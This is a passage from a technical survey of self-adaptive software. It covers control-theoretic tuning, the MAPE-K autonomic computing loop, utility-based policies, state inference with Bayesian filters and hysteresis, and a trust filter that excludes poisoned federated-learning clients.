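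A self-tuning or adaptive controller goes further. It keeps re-estimating its model while it runs and recalculates its gains from the latest estimate. DB2's memory tuner works this way, according to Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues, in *Introduction to Control Theory And Its Application to Computing Systems*. The database divides a fixed amount of memory among pools that serve different purposes, such as caching data and sorting. There is no natural setpoint here, because the aim is to save as much time as possible. But the best division has a recognisable mark: an extra page of memory saves the same time in every pool, unless a pool is already at its minimum size. If it didn't, moving a page would help. So the tuner uses the average benefit across the $N$ pools as the setpoint for each one:

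$$u_i(k+1) = u_i(k) - \frac{1-p}{b_i(k)}\left(y_i(k) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j(k)\right)$$

Here $u_i$ is the size of pool $i$, $y_i$ is the time saved per extra page, and $p$ is the pole the designer wants. The coefficient $b_i(k)$ is the current estimate of how growth in the pool changes the benefit of further growth. It is negative because returns diminish, so a pool with an above-average benefit gets more memory. A change in workload changes the estimate, and therefore the gain. In a test with 20 pools, the sizes converged in about 80 one-minute intervals and throughput tripled. But the test began with most of the memory in a single pool, which few administrators would allow. Hellerstein and colleagues made a fairer comparison. In their preliminary tests, control-based memory allocation performed almost 60% better on complex queries than an expert's settings.

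An adaptive controller contains two loops, one that controls the system and a slower one that re-estimates the model. In an Apache controller that Hellerstein describes, both loops used measurements smoothed by the same filter. Heavy smoothing meant the server took 3.5 minutes to settle. Lighter smoothing shortened that time but made the model estimates fluctuate, which made the output erratic. Giving each loop its own filter solved the problem, because the controller had to act within seconds or minutes while the model should change over tens of minutes.

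Gain scheduling avoids estimating a model on the live system. The designer works out gains in advance for several known conditions, and a measured signal selects among them or blends them. Maziz, Robu and colleagues (2026), in *LPV Control for Dynamic Power Capping in High-Performance Computing under Mixed Workloads*, studied a controller that limits a processor's power while keeping a program at, say, 90% of its full speed. Programs alternate between phases of heavy calculation and phases of waiting for memory, and extra power helps much less in one than in the other. An indicator $\beta$ runs from 0 for pure memory work to 1 for pure calculation, and sets the proportional gain by

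$$K_P(\beta) = (1-\beta) \times 0.0213 + \beta \times 4.3161$$

with a similar formula for the integral gain. The two extremes differ by a factor of about 200, so no single gain could suit both. Tuning and control meet in this formula, since its numbers come from tuning each condition separately. The indicator resembles an operating state, except that it slides along a scale.

The scheduled controller handles abrupt transitions poorly. Its typical tracking error was 2.69 when the workload changed gradually and 5.32 when it changed abruptly. Hard switches between whole controllers can also destabilise a loop. Maziz and colleagues compared the scheduled controller with a linear parameter-varying (LPV) controller, which they computed from both models together, under conditions meant to keep the loop stable at every blend of the two. The LPV controller's error rose only from 1.63 to 1.76. Both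 results come from simulations in which the controller received the true value of $\beta$ without delay. A real system would have to infer $\beta$ from hardware counters, and its estimate would sometimes be late or wrong.

All of this demands more mathematics than most administrators have. Diao, Hellerstein and colleagues (2003), in *Managing Web server performance with AutoTune agents*, tried to automate the engineer's part as well. Their three agents are ordinary programs, written two decades before language-model agents:

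1. The modelling agent varies two Apache settings, the connection limit and the time the server keeps an idle connection open, in slow waves. It records processor and memory use and fits a linear model to the result.
2. The design agent calculates the gains that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared settings.
3. The run-time agent applies those gains every five seconds.

People still have to specify the range each setting may take, how long a change takes to have its full effect, and how much each measurement fluctuates by chance. Rough estimates are enough because feedback corrects for moderate errors in the model. The administrator then sets the targets, which in the test were 50% processor use and 60% memory use. The server reached them in about 50 intervals, a little over four minutes. When the researchers added requests for computed pages, which the modelling agent had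 never encountered, the server returned to its targets in about 20 intervals without a new model. The agents built a joint model because each setting can affect both measurements. The group had already studied this problem in *Using MIMO Feedback Control to Enforce Policies for Interrelated Metrics* (Diao, Gandhi and colleagues, 2002).

### Does software suit this mathematics?

The IBM group built its models by fitting equations to measurements. This was its answer to sceptics, who point out that no known laws predict how a web server will respond to a new connection limit the way the laws of heat predict how a furnace behaves. The group also used theory where it existed. Hellerstein reports that a standard queueing model explained over 90% of the variation in response times on a three-server shopping site. The model does not have to be exact. Abdelzaher and colleagues describe a controller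 for four processors that had only rough estimates of how long each task would take. When the researchers made every task take 50% longer, the controller ran tasks less often and brought all four processors back to their setpoints within 100 seconds. The loop provably stays stable as long as the true times lie within a certain range of the estimates.

That answer works near the measured conditions. Domino's gain varied with the time of day, and a database failure can change the equations themselves. *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems* (2025) grants that engineers can analyse a simple control loop completely, but argues that the control relations in modern adaptive software are too rich for it. Designers can then use control theory to find the questions they have to answer, such as which properties matter most to control. This claim is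 more modest than the IBM group's, and the DB2 results fit it well. The theory led the developers to look for a usable setting and a way to estimate the baseline, and the loop helped a great deal but did not meet its target exactly.

The equations also assume that settings can take any value in a range, but many software settings can't. Gallone, Bliudze and colleagues (2025), in *Fancy Some Chips for Your TeaStore?*, simulated an online shop in which a controller changes the size of an image cache to keep response times at 4 seconds. A response takes 0.3 seconds, plus 2 seconds for every image missing from the cache, so it can take 2.3 or 4.3 seconds but never 4. The cache size kept jittering around 37 images. This is harmless in a simulation, but Abdelzaher and colleagues note that every change in a pool's size on a live database requires disk operations.

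Designers can sometimes get around this by adding a setting that varies continuously. A backup is either running or paused, but the fraction of time it spends paused can take any value from 0 to 1. Hellerstein says that such changes to the product were often necessary. This approach doesn't work for actions with no natural order, such as calling an engineer and sending requests to another site. Neither is a larger or smaller amount of the other, so no gain can convert an error into a choice between them.

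Goals can also conflict. A site may promise each class of customer a maximum response time, and in an overload it may be impossible to keep any of the promises. One solution that Hellerstein describes is to control the ratios between the delays, so that everyone's service gets worse in agreed proportions. Model predictive control handles conflicts more generally. At every step the controller uses its model to predict the next several steps, and finds the sequence of actions that minimises a cost such as

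$$J = \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} Q\,(y(i) - r(i))^2 + P\,u(i)^2$$

while keeping every setting and measurement within stated limits. $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead, and the weights $Q$ and $P$ say how much a missed target matters compared with the cost of acting. The controller carries out only the first action, takes new measurements and solves the problem again.

That method handles conflicting goals by giving each a weight, but the right weights may depend on circumstances. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second layer above the predictive controller. In one test case, a program controls a room's heating, humidity and lighting, with a low bill, comfort and suitable brightness as competing goals. In extreme weather the upper layer gives comfort more weight, and the lower layer then uses the new weights to calculate different actions.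 The paper reports that adding the upper layer improved performance in both of its test cases. This layer plays the role of the user who turns up the thermostat's dial, but people still have to supply its rules for which goal matters when.

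## The third view: the MAPE-K loop, management from goals and a model of the system

A feedback controller needs a target. In IBM's experiments, people set the targets, such as 66% processor use or a backup that slows normal work by at most 30%. A company with thousands of connected machines would need thousands of such targets, and many would conflict. People who hold the third view want administrators to say only what the business needs, and software to work out the targets and settings and rearrange the system's parts if that helps.

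### Too many settings for people to manage

The programme began in October 2001, when Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, published the manifesto *Autonomic Computing*. Horn argued that complexity had become the computer industry's main obstacle. Some operating environments contained more than 30 million lines of code written by over 4,000 programmers. A single server could have hundreds of possible configurations, a company might own thousands of servers, and the best configuration could change within minutes. Horn argued that hiring more staff would not be enough, citing estimates that a billion people online would need over 200 million computing workers, close to the population of the United States.

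The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which adjusts heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. Horn also used the body to argue against automating one part at a time. A faster heartbeat would be disastrous without matching changes in breathing and blood pressure, and a self-managing storage system is of little use if nobody can manage the programs that search it. He conceded that making computing simpler for administrators would, paradoxically, require engineers to build systems that are more complex inside.

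In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess set out four aims. A self-configuring system fits new components in by itself. A self-optimising system keeps looking for better settings. A self-healing system detects, diagnoses and repairs faults, and a self-protecting system defends itself against attacks and cascading failures. Parameter tuning is only part of self-optimisation, one of the four aims.

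The building block is the autonomic element, which consists of an autonomic manager and whatever it manages, such as a disk, a database or a whole business. An element that needs storage can request it from another, which accepts only if the request is consistent with its own goals. Kephart and Chess knew that elements adapting to one another can become unstable. They expected people to hand over control gradually, first letting the software collect information, then advise, and only later act.

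### One incident, step by step

MAPE-K stands for Monitor, Analyze, Plan and Execute over shared Knowledge. In *The Autonomic Computing Architecture*, a set of IBM slides, Telford (2004) specifies that Monitor passes a symptom to Analyze, Analyze passes a type of change to Plan, and Plan passes a plan to Execute. The manager reads the managed system through sensors and changes it through effectors, which are interfaces for giving it commands.

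Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that installs an upgrade with five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. They divide the work that follows among several elements, but it also fits into a single loop:

| Step | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Test results and log files from the new modules | A symptom: three modules have given faulty output since the upgrade |
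| Analyze | The symptom, and a policy that output must be correct | A type of change: go back to the old version |
| Plan | The type of change, and a record of what the upgrade replaced | A plan: stop the new modules, restore the old ones, repeat the tests |
| Execute | The plan | Commands to the accounting system, whose effects appear in the next readings |

All four steps share a store called Knowledge, which holds the policies, the system's configuration and what the manager has learned about earlier faults. In *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart (2005) describes one useful part of this store, a database that pairs known symptoms with remedies. Such a database is difficult to fill and to search effectively.

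In this example the system returns to the old version first and diagnoses the fault afterwards. One component keeps a map of which modules depend on which, and another uses the map and the logs to infer which of the three suspected modules is faulty. If two of them take their input from the third, for instance, the third is probably the faulty one. A human developer then receives a report and fixes the module. The manifesto recommended this order because customers need the service back more urgently than they need an explanation.

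Even a rough diagnosis can be enough for a repair. Kephart describes research on restarting a single faulty component, which can take tenths of a second, while restarting a whole application takes from ten seconds to several minutes. The method depends on telling working components from failed ones, because too many false alarms slow the system with needless restarts and missed failures leave it broken.

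### Three kinds of policy

A manager needs a policy that specifies when a change is necessary and which change to make. In 2004, Kephart and William Walsh of IBM distinguished action policies, goal policies and utility functions. An example from *A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) can illustrate all three. In it, a site's web servers should respond within 2 seconds, and its application servers, which do the computing behind the pages, within 1 second.

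Suppose that the site has six machines, of which two are web servers, three are application servers and one is spare. Under today's load, $n$ web servers respond in $6/n$ seconds and $m$ application servers in $4/m$ seconds. Web responses take 3 seconds and application responses take 1.33, so both are too slow.

An action policy specifies what to do when an event occurs and a condition holds. One rule might be "if web responses take over 2 seconds and a machine is free, make it a web server", with a matching rule for the application servers. If both rules apply when only one machine is free, someone has to decide which takes priority. Huebscher and McCann point out that such conflicts may not appear until the system is running. Action policies are simple to write and take little computation to run, but their author has to know the system well enough to be sure that each action is the right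 response.

A goal policy specifies the desired state and leaves the manager to work out how to reach it. The manager therefore needs a model that predicts the effect of each action, such as the two formulas above, and a way to plan. Under this model, meeting the goals takes three web servers and four application servers, one more machine than the site has. A goal policy only divides states into acceptable and unacceptable, so it gives the manager no basis for preferring one unacceptable state to another.

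A utility function gives every state a number. Suppose the site earns $100 an hour, minus $30 for each second that web responses exceed their limit and $60 for each second that application responses exceed theirs:

| Web and application servers | Web response | Application response | Goals met | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | Web only | $40 |
| 3 and 3 | 2.0 s | 1.33 s | Web only | $80 |
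| 2 and 4 | 3.0 s | 1.0 s | Application only | $70 |

The manager should make the spare machine a web server. The designer had to supply two prices as well as the model to get this answer. Huebscher and McCann consider this the main weakness of utility functions, because the designer must assign a number to everything that should influence the decision.

Kephart (2011), in *The Utility of Utility*, gives the general procedure. Let $C$ be the settings that the manager controls, $O$ the conditions it can only observe, and $S(C; O)$ the model's prediction of the resulting service. If $U$ is the utility function, the manager chooses

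$$C^*(O) = \arg\max_{C}\; U(S(C; O))$$

and solves the problem again whenever $O$ changes. In the example, $C$ is the division of machines, $O$ is the load and $S$ is the pair of response times. A database tuner solves a similar problem, but it has to run the workload to learn each score. The manager calculates the scores from its model, which can be much faster but gives wrong answers if the model is wrong.

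Keeping the goal separate from the model means that the goal can stay the same when the system changes. Kephart and colleagues used a utility function to balance energy use against temperature in a data centre with two air-conditioning units. At first, the best setting was to run both fans at 60% of full speed. When the researchers attached air ducts to the racks, the relation between fan speed and temperature changed. The best setting was now to turn off one fan and run the other at 60%, which raised the energy savings from 12% to 14%. The researchers had to update the model but could keep the same goal.

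The difficulty of the optimisation depends on the shape of the utility function. Balasubramanian, Desmarais and colleagues, in *Characterizing Problems for Realizing Policies in Self-Adaptive and Self-Managing Systems*, studied a greedy method that assigns resources one at a time, each to the server where it adds the most utility. When each resource can go to only one server, the method finds the best allocation if the benefits add up. If returns diminish, so that a resource adds less the more a server already has, the method achieves at least half of the best possible total. Without either structure, it has no guarantee.

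### Two applications compete for three servers

Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, tested management by utility on a small cluster at IBM, where two applications shared three servers. One application simulated an electronic trading site. Its utility was about 1,000 when the average response time was short and fell steeply to zero around 30 milliseconds. The other ran long batch jobs, and its utility rose with the number of servers it had, but on a much smaller scale.

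Each application had its own manager, which calculated $\hat U_i(R_i)$, the most utility that application $i$ could obtain from $R_i$ servers. A central arbiter then solved

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\; \sum_i \hat U_i(R_i) \quad \text{with } \sum_i R_i = 3$$

The arbiter needed no information about what the applications did, so engineers could add another application without changing the arbiter. For the trading site's model, the researchers had measured response times at several loads with one, two and three servers, spending 15 minutes on each measurement.

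At low demand, the trading site got one server and the batch jobs got two. When demand rose, the trading site got a second server. Then demand rose so high that even three servers could not bring the response time low enough to earn any utility, so the arbiter gave all three to the batch jobs. After the peak, three servers could again earn the trading site a utility of nearly 1,000, and the arbiter gave it all three. Later in the same run, the researchers moved the drop in the utility curve from 30 to 40 milliseconds, so three servers were enough to earn the trading site some utility even at the next peak.

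Walsh and colleagues present this as correct behaviour, and it is correct for the function they wrote, but it left the trading site with no servers at its busiest moment. Few owners would want that, because customers generally prefer a slow answer to none, and the function valued both at zero. A steep curve like this one also breaks the condition of diminishing returns, because one server may be worthless to the site when three are worth 1,000. The researchers list other unsolved problems. Their calculation left out the penalty for moving a server between applications, and measuring every combination in advance would be impractical in a larger data centre.

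### When the stated goal is the wrong one

In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess expected self-management to reduce human error greatly, but warned that it would also "greatly magnify the consequences" of any mistake in specifying goals. A policy affects the system indirectly, through many automatic decisions, so a mistake in it is hard to trace. An attacker who altered a high-level policy would gain far more power than one who changed a single setting.

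Kephart later gave an example in which a reasonable-looking function ranks states badly. An administrator wants to save energy while keeping ten temperature sensors below a limit. One way to write this is to give each sensor a score of 1 below the limit and 0 above it, multiply the ten scores together, and multiply the result by the value of the energy saved. The utility is then zero if one sensor is too hot, and also zero if all ten are. Most administrators would much prefer the first case. Kephart's remedy is to replace the sudden step with a smooth one:

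$$u(T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(T_{\max} - T)}}$$

With a limit of 80°F, the product of the scores is about 0.12 if nine sensors read 75 degrees and one reads 81, but less than a billionth if all ten read 81. The manager can therefore raise the product by cooling the other nine sensors even when it can't cool the tenth.

The choice of utility function also matters when nothing has gone wrong. In another of Kephart's experiments, a manager moved work onto fewer servers and switched off the rest. It could save up to 65% of the power without breaking any service agreement, but the results varied considerably among three utility functions. Under the first, the manager always met the agreements; under the second, it always maximised performance; and under the third, it would trade a 10% loss of performance for a 10% saving in power.

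People may not know all their goals in advance. Kephart reports on IBM researchers who watched administrators at work. Even a policy that seems easy to program, such as "update the operating system every four months", has exceptions. An administrator may postpone an update because it might be incompatible with other software or because the system is too busy to shut down. The studies suggested that people develop policies by trying and revising them, so a manager has to allow for exceptions that nobody wrote down.

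Kephart and Chess wanted two kinds of protection: better ways for people to express goals, and systems that behave reasonably even when the goals are wrong. A manager should check new goals for contradictions, danger and demands its resources can't meet. In an overload, it should explain the problem to an operator and offer alternatives. The arbiter in the trading experiment did not check its goals this way.

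### Testing a change on a model first

The models so far predict a system's performance. Architecture-based adaptation uses a model of the system's structure, which describes its components, such as servers and databases, and its connectors, the communication links between them. The model also contains constraints, such as a maximum response time or a rule that every client must have a server. Sensor readings keep the model up to date while the system runs.

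The best-known framework of this kind is Rainbow, which David Garlan, Bradley Schmerl and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2004. It grew out of their earlier work on Acme, a language for describing software architectures. Huebscher and McCann explain that a designer writing an action policy has to list the events that call for a response, whereas a designer using an architectural model states constraints that must always hold. Any violation shows that the system needs adapting, and a repair strategy defines how to restore the constraint.

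Rainbow can choose among several strategies by utility. Suppose a news site breaks its response-time constraint and has two possible repairs: renting more servers or sending pages without pictures. The designer scores the expected result of each from 0 to 1 on speed, content and cost, and gives these qualities weights that add up to 1. The numbers here are invented:

| Strategy | Speed | Content | Cost | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
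|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent more servers | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Send pages without pictures | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

An owner who cares somewhat more about content should rent servers, and one who cares somewhat more about cost should drop the pictures. Owners can switch between these behaviours by changing two weights, without editing the strategies.

The manager can also try a repair on the model before applying it to the real system. If the changed model violates a constraint, the manager rejects the plan. This is a strong safeguard only if the model closely matches the system. Huebscher and McCann note that changes in the system always reach the model after some delay. A manager may therefore plan a repair for an overloaded server that has already recovered or now needs a different repair.

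If only one machine holds the model and that machine fails, the whole system loses its manager. In some work with Darwin, another architecture language, every component kept its own copy of the model. This removes the single point of failure, but the copies have to stay identical, and the method for keeping them identical stops working if a network fault cuts some components off from the others.

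Huebscher and McCann also consider an approach "very limited" if the manager relies only on its current readings. The manager should keep an internal state, as a model-based agent does. An architectural model is a detailed internal state, and an operating state such as "degraded" is a much smaller one.

### MAPE above, feedback control below

A MAPE-K manager and a feedback controller both measure, decide and act, which raises the question of what the manager's additional components are for. Weyns, Litoiu, Schmerl (one of Rainbow's designers) and colleagues compared the two in *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* (2021).

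They consider control theory best at holding a measurement at a target despite disturbances. If a linear model is adequate, engineers can check the loop's stability before switching it on. Control theory also suits simple actions, such as changing one setting, but is less suited to actions with several steps, such as restoring the old modules of an accounting system.

MAPE can handle such sequences. It can also add and remove components, combine readings from many sources, balance goals of different kinds and plan over long periods. Weyns and colleagues credit control theory with stability guarantees that they do not claim for MAPE. A manager can check a plan against its model, but this does not prove that a long series of sensible plans will bring the system to a stable state.

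Weyns and colleagues therefore combined the two in a design for a cloud service, which has four layers:

1. The goal layer turns the owner's wishes, such as a budget and satisfied users, into measurable goals for response time and cost.
2. The MAPE layer decides every few minutes how many virtual machines the service needs, and sets a response-time target for each part of it.
3. The control layer adjusts settings such as the number of threads, within milliseconds or seconds, to meet those targets.
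4. The system layer is the cloud service itself.

Machine learning supplies forecasts of the load and of interference from other programs in the same cloud.

The control layer also has to report when its task has become impossible. Each controller calculates how many units of computing capacity it would use if there were no limit, and compares this with the maximum it has:

$$\text{need} = \frac{\text{desired capacity} - \text{maximum capacity}}{\text{maximum capacity}}$$

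If a controller could use 12 threads but is allowed only 8, it reports a need of 0.5. The MAPE layer should not act on a brief spike in this number, but if the value stays high, it should add capacity or change the targets.

Weyns and colleagues simulated a simplified service with three parts and a randomly varying load. The controllers kept response times on target when they had enough capacity, and they coped better with temporary shortages when the MAPE layer was active. The evidence is graphs from one simulated run, which Weyns and colleagues call an initial evaluation. They leave open how to guarantee that the combined system will meet its goals. This is a serious gap because such guarantees are a main reason for using control theory.

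IBM's architecture had a similar hierarchy, but with MAPE loops at every level. In one of Telford's examples, a storage manager has the goal of recovering devices within 15 minutes of a failure. The backup managers below it have a more specific instruction to synchronise their log files every five minutes. Administrators could in principle set only the 15-minute goal and let the upper manager work out the instructions for the managers below it.

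### What reached products

In 2004, Telford placed most customers at the lowest levels of IBM's scale, where they set parameters by hand or wrote scripts to carry out a fixed series of actions. Action policies and goal policies were at higher levels.

IBM had trouble getting its utility-based prototype into products. Kephart describes two products that had to work together, one that assigned servers and one that ran applications. The researchers wanted the server-assigning product to request estimates of how valuable a given number of servers would be. But it was built to request estimates of how often the application would miss its response-time goal, while the other product reported its needs in processor cycles per second. The products also had different release schedules, so the researchers had to introduce the new method in stages. In 2005, Kephart had already called for a common language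 of goals, because databases, storage and workload managers each optimised something different.

Action policies were easier to sell. A Broadcom manual for managing virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine) gives a typical example. If a virtual machine's processor use rises above 50%, the software increases that machine's share of the processor, and if it falls below 30%, the software reduces the share. The gap between the two thresholds serves the same purpose as hysteresis in a thermostat.

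Kubernetes made goal policies routine. Its controllers work towards whatever state an operator declares, such as four running copies of a program, and an autoscaler can change the declared number. In its basic form, the autoscaler calculates

$$\text{new copies} = \left\lceil \text{current copies} \times \frac{\text{current reading}}{\text{target reading}} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If four copies use 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, the autoscaler asks for six. This gives a small hierarchy in which the autoscaler sets a goal and the controller below it carries the goal out.

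These loops monitor, compare and act, but they do very little of the analysis that Kephart and Chess had in mind. The formula assumes that the load will spread evenly over the new copies. It includes no diagnosis and no model of the program's dependencies. If a database fails and leaves the web servers waiting at 30% processor use, the same formula halves the number of copies, which may do no harm but doesn't help the database. The part of their vision that became ordinary practice is declaring a desired state, with simple arithmetic used for the planning.

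### Four steps without a method

A common criticism of MAPE-K is that it names the steps without saying how to do them, so almost any adaptive program fits the diagram. Weyns and colleagues grant that all forms of control are likely to include one or more of the four activities, and they use MAPE as a label for a family of techniques for adapting software.

The MAPE-K diagram does not specify which decision should take priority when two decisions made within the loop conflict. Kephart gave the example of a database that has to answer a certain number of queries per minute and make a full backup every 24 hours. Its optimiser calculates that the queries need 25% more bandwidth and 10% more memory, while its planner determines that the backup must start at once and run at high priority. These decisions may conflict, but even detecting a conflict is hard because the software expresses them in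 different terms and may make them at different times.

One reply is that a shared diagram is useful even if it isn't a method. Huebscher and McCann used its parts to organise their survey. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025), an essay on her doctoral research, uses MAPE-K mainly to explain how the parts of a system relate. She sees the decision itself as the hard part, because a manager choosing a new configuration should weigh its expected benefits against the overhead of changing and against risks such as a loss of safety or privacy. She proposes a template that helps software architects define these quantities before the system runs. She tested it by asking experienced professionals for their opinions, which can show whether architects understand the template and find it useful, but not whether it makes systems adapt better.

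Parashar (2025), in *Autonomic Computing Rebooted*, would use artificial intelligence, including language models, to carry out the steps of the loop. He thinks that managers which learn from operating data can replace a static, rule-bound process. They would work across sensors, local computers and distant data centres, which differ much more than the machines in the company data centres of 2001. In emergencies, when a decision has to be ready by a deadline, he proposes that the manager aim instead for an answer that is good enough, and consider whether further computing is worthwhile. His article is a call for research and reports no experiments. He warns that loops built on AI will inherit its problems with security, privacy, explanation and accountability.

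## The fourth view: inferring an operating state and choosing the action that fits it

People who hold the fourth view fill the Analyze and Plan steps of MAPE-K with something very small. A supervisor sorts the latest signals into one of a few named states, and a table written in advance gives the action for each state. With $o_t$ as the signals at time $t$ and $z_t$ as the state, the design is

$$z_t = g(z_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(z_t)$$

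This is a model-based agent whose internal state has only a handful of values. A table covering every combination of ten signals that can each be low, medium or high would need 59,049 rows, while a table covering four states needs only four. An engineer can check all four rows, which is why supporters recommend such logic for safety-critical systems. The difficult part is inferring the state with $g$, because even a correct table gives the wrong action if the inferred state is wrong.

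### Threshold rules

The simplest $g$ compares each signal with a threshold and counts the results. Take a web service with three signs of trouble: many errors, high latency and a long queue of waiting requests. Suppose that errors are high in 35% of degraded minutes and 5% of normal ones. Latency and queue length are each high in 80% of degraded minutes and 20% of normal ones. If the signals vary independently within each state, the rules perform as follows:

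| Report "degraded" when | Degraded minutes caught | False alarms in normal minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Any signal is high | 97% | 39% |
| At least two are high | 75% | 5.6% |
| All three are high | 22% | 0.2% |

If the service is degraded only 5% of the time, nearly three in five of the middle rule's alarms are false, because normal minutes are far more common than degraded ones. Counting signals also gives each one equal weight, although high errors are stronger evidence of trouble than high latency.

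### Weighing the evidence

Bayes' theorem weights each signal by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reading in the degraded state divided by its probability in the normal state. High errors have a ratio of 35/5 = 7. High latency and a long queue each have a ratio of 80/20 = 4. The supervisor starts from the prior odds of "degraded" and multiplies by the ratio for each signal:

$$\frac{P(\text{degraded} \mid \text{signals})}{P(\text{normal} \mid \text{signals})} = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 7 \times 4 \times 4 \approx 5.9$$

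High errors alone raise the probability of "degraded" from 0.05 to 0.269. Adding high latency raises it to 0.596, and adding the long queue raises it to 0.855. (The smaller figures leave out the signals that the supervisor has not yet read, rather than assuming they are low.)

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent once the state is known. Latency and queue length aren't, because a request that waits in a queue takes longer to answer. A burst of visitors can raise both while the service is healthy. Suppose that, in minutes when latency is high, the queue is also long 90% of the time in the degraded state and 60% in the normal state. After the supervisor has counted the latency, the queue's ratio is 90/60 = 1.5, and the correct probability is 0.69. Using a ratio of 4 for the queue counts much of the same evidence twice.

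This error can change the action. Let $c_f$ be the cost of intervening when nothing is wrong and $c_m$ the cost of failing to intervene when something is. Intervening has the lower expected cost when

$$P(\text{degraded} \mid \text{signals}) > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a needless intervention does three times as much harm as a missed one, the supervisor should act only when the probability that intervention is needed exceeds 0.75. It therefore acts at 0.855 but waits for more evidence at 0.69.

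### Using the previous state

These calculations start from the same prior every minute, but a service that was probably degraded a minute ago is more likely than usual to be degraded now. A Bayesian filter therefore carries its last estimate forward. For each state $j$ it calculates

$$p_t(j) \propto P(o_t \mid j) \sum_i P(j \mid i)\, p_{t-1}(i)$$

The sum predicts the present state from the previous estimate and the chance of moving from each state $i$ to $j$. The other factor corrects the prediction with the new signals.

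Suppose a normal service becomes degraded with probability 0.005 each minute, and a degraded one recovers with probability 0.095. These rates keep the long-run share of degraded minutes at 5%. If errors are high for three minutes in a row, the filter's estimates of the probability that the service is degraded are 0.27, 0.70 and 0.92. If errors are high for one minute and then return to normal, the estimates are 0.27, 0.18 and 0.12. The filter can separate a passing disturbance from a lasting fault with only one signal. It can also be overconfident in a new way, because it counts each minute's reading as fresh evidence even when a single burst of retries caused all three high readings.

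A hidden Markov model supplies the probabilities that such a filter needs when there is a fixed list of states that can't be observed directly. It has one table for moves between states and another for the signals each state tends to produce. Standard algorithms can estimate both tables from old, unlabelled logs. States learned this way have no names, so an engineer has to work out what each one means and whether it needs its own action. An engineer can also write rules into the first table. For example, setting the probability of a move from "degraded" to "normal" to zero forces the service to pass through "recovering", where it returns to full operation in steps.

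### Hysteresis

A probability still has to become a state. With a single threshold of 0.75, estimates of 0.72, 0.78, 0.73, 0.77 and 0.74 would make the supervisor change state four times in five minutes. Each change might move traffic between datacentres. Hysteresis uses a higher threshold for entering the state than for leaving it:

$$z_t = \begin{cases} \text{degraded} & \text{if } p_t > 0.75 \\ \text{normal} & \text{if } p_t < 0.40 \\ z_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

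The same five estimates now cause one change, because the last line makes the new state depend on the old one whenever the evidence is ambiguous.

Hysteresis delays the return to normal. Suppose errors drop back to their usual level after the three minutes of high errors in the filter example. The estimate falls below 0.75 after two minutes but takes four to fall below 0.40, so users get two more minutes of reduced service. The designer has to make the gap between the two thresholds wider than the estimate's ordinary fluctuation, but no wider than necessary. Many designers also set a dwell time.

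### States that depend on the agent's own actions

A hidden Markov model describes a system that changes by itself, so it leaves out the supervisor's actions. Adding them gives a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent may be unable to see the state directly. *Distributed Intelligence in the Computing Continuum with Active Inference* (Casamayor Pujol, Sedlak and colleagues, 2025) uses three such models to run a video service. A camera sends images to a computer, which blurs the faces and passes the images to a phone or vehicle. Each of the three devices has its own agent. For example, the camera's agent can raise or lower the frame rate and resolution by one step, and the computer's agent can switch its graphics processor on or off.

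An agent chooses the plan $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\ln P(o \mid C)] - \mathbb{E}[D_{KL}(Q(s \mid o)\,\|\,Q(s))]$$

The first term favours plans likely to produce the outcomes $o$ that the designer prefers, as encoded in $C$. The second measures how much the agent's beliefs $Q$ would change, so it favours plans from which the agent would learn more about the state $s$. The agent may therefore try an action partly to learn its effects.

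In simulations based on recorded measurements, the agents met their service targets more than 90% of the time when people had supplied tested models of how the system responds. When the agents had to learn those models while running, the figure was about 80%. A reinforcement-learning system achieved similar results but needed extensive training first.

Casamayor Pujol and colleagues assumed that every measurement reveals the state exactly. This is reasonable for their service, because software can read a frame rate directly, but it means the experiments tested how well agents choose actions in a known state, not how well they infer a hidden one. The models are also far larger than a table of named conditions. The camera's agent alone has 810 possible states and nine combined actions, so a single table of its transitions would have about 5.9 million entries. The researchers avoided this by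 listing, for each variable, only the few others that influence it.

### The trust filter

Shepherd and colleagues' thesis about control and tuning grew out of earlier work on federated learning, in which a server must decide which clients' updates to include in the shared model. Hathout, Shepherd and colleagues (2025) assume in *Adaptive Trust Management for Data Poisoning Attacks in MEC-Based FL Infrastructures* that no device is trustworthy by default. Their framework validates each device's data before every training round and checks the device's model before adding it to the shared one. They report that the shared model stayed accurate even when many devices were malicious.

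The group's later filter, called ATSSSF, replaces a yes-or-no judgement with a score. Shepherd, Dagiuklas and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Aware Federated Learning for Secure Bone Healing Stage Interpretation in e-Health*, give its steps for each round:

1. The server collects four measures of how well each client's model classifies: accuracy, precision, recall and a combination of the last two called F1.
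2. It compares each client with two imaginary ones, one with the best value that any client achieved on every measure and one with the worst. If $S_i^+$ is client $i$'s distance from the best and $S_i^-$ its distance from the worst, its trust score is $T_i = S_i^-/(S_i^+ + S_i^-)$.
3. It smooths the score over time with $\hat T_i \leftarrow \alpha T_i + (1-\alpha)\hat T_i$, so a small $\alpha$ makes trust change slowly.
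4. It leaves out clients whose smoothed trust is below 0.75, up to three per round, and readmits a client after two rounds in a row above that threshold.

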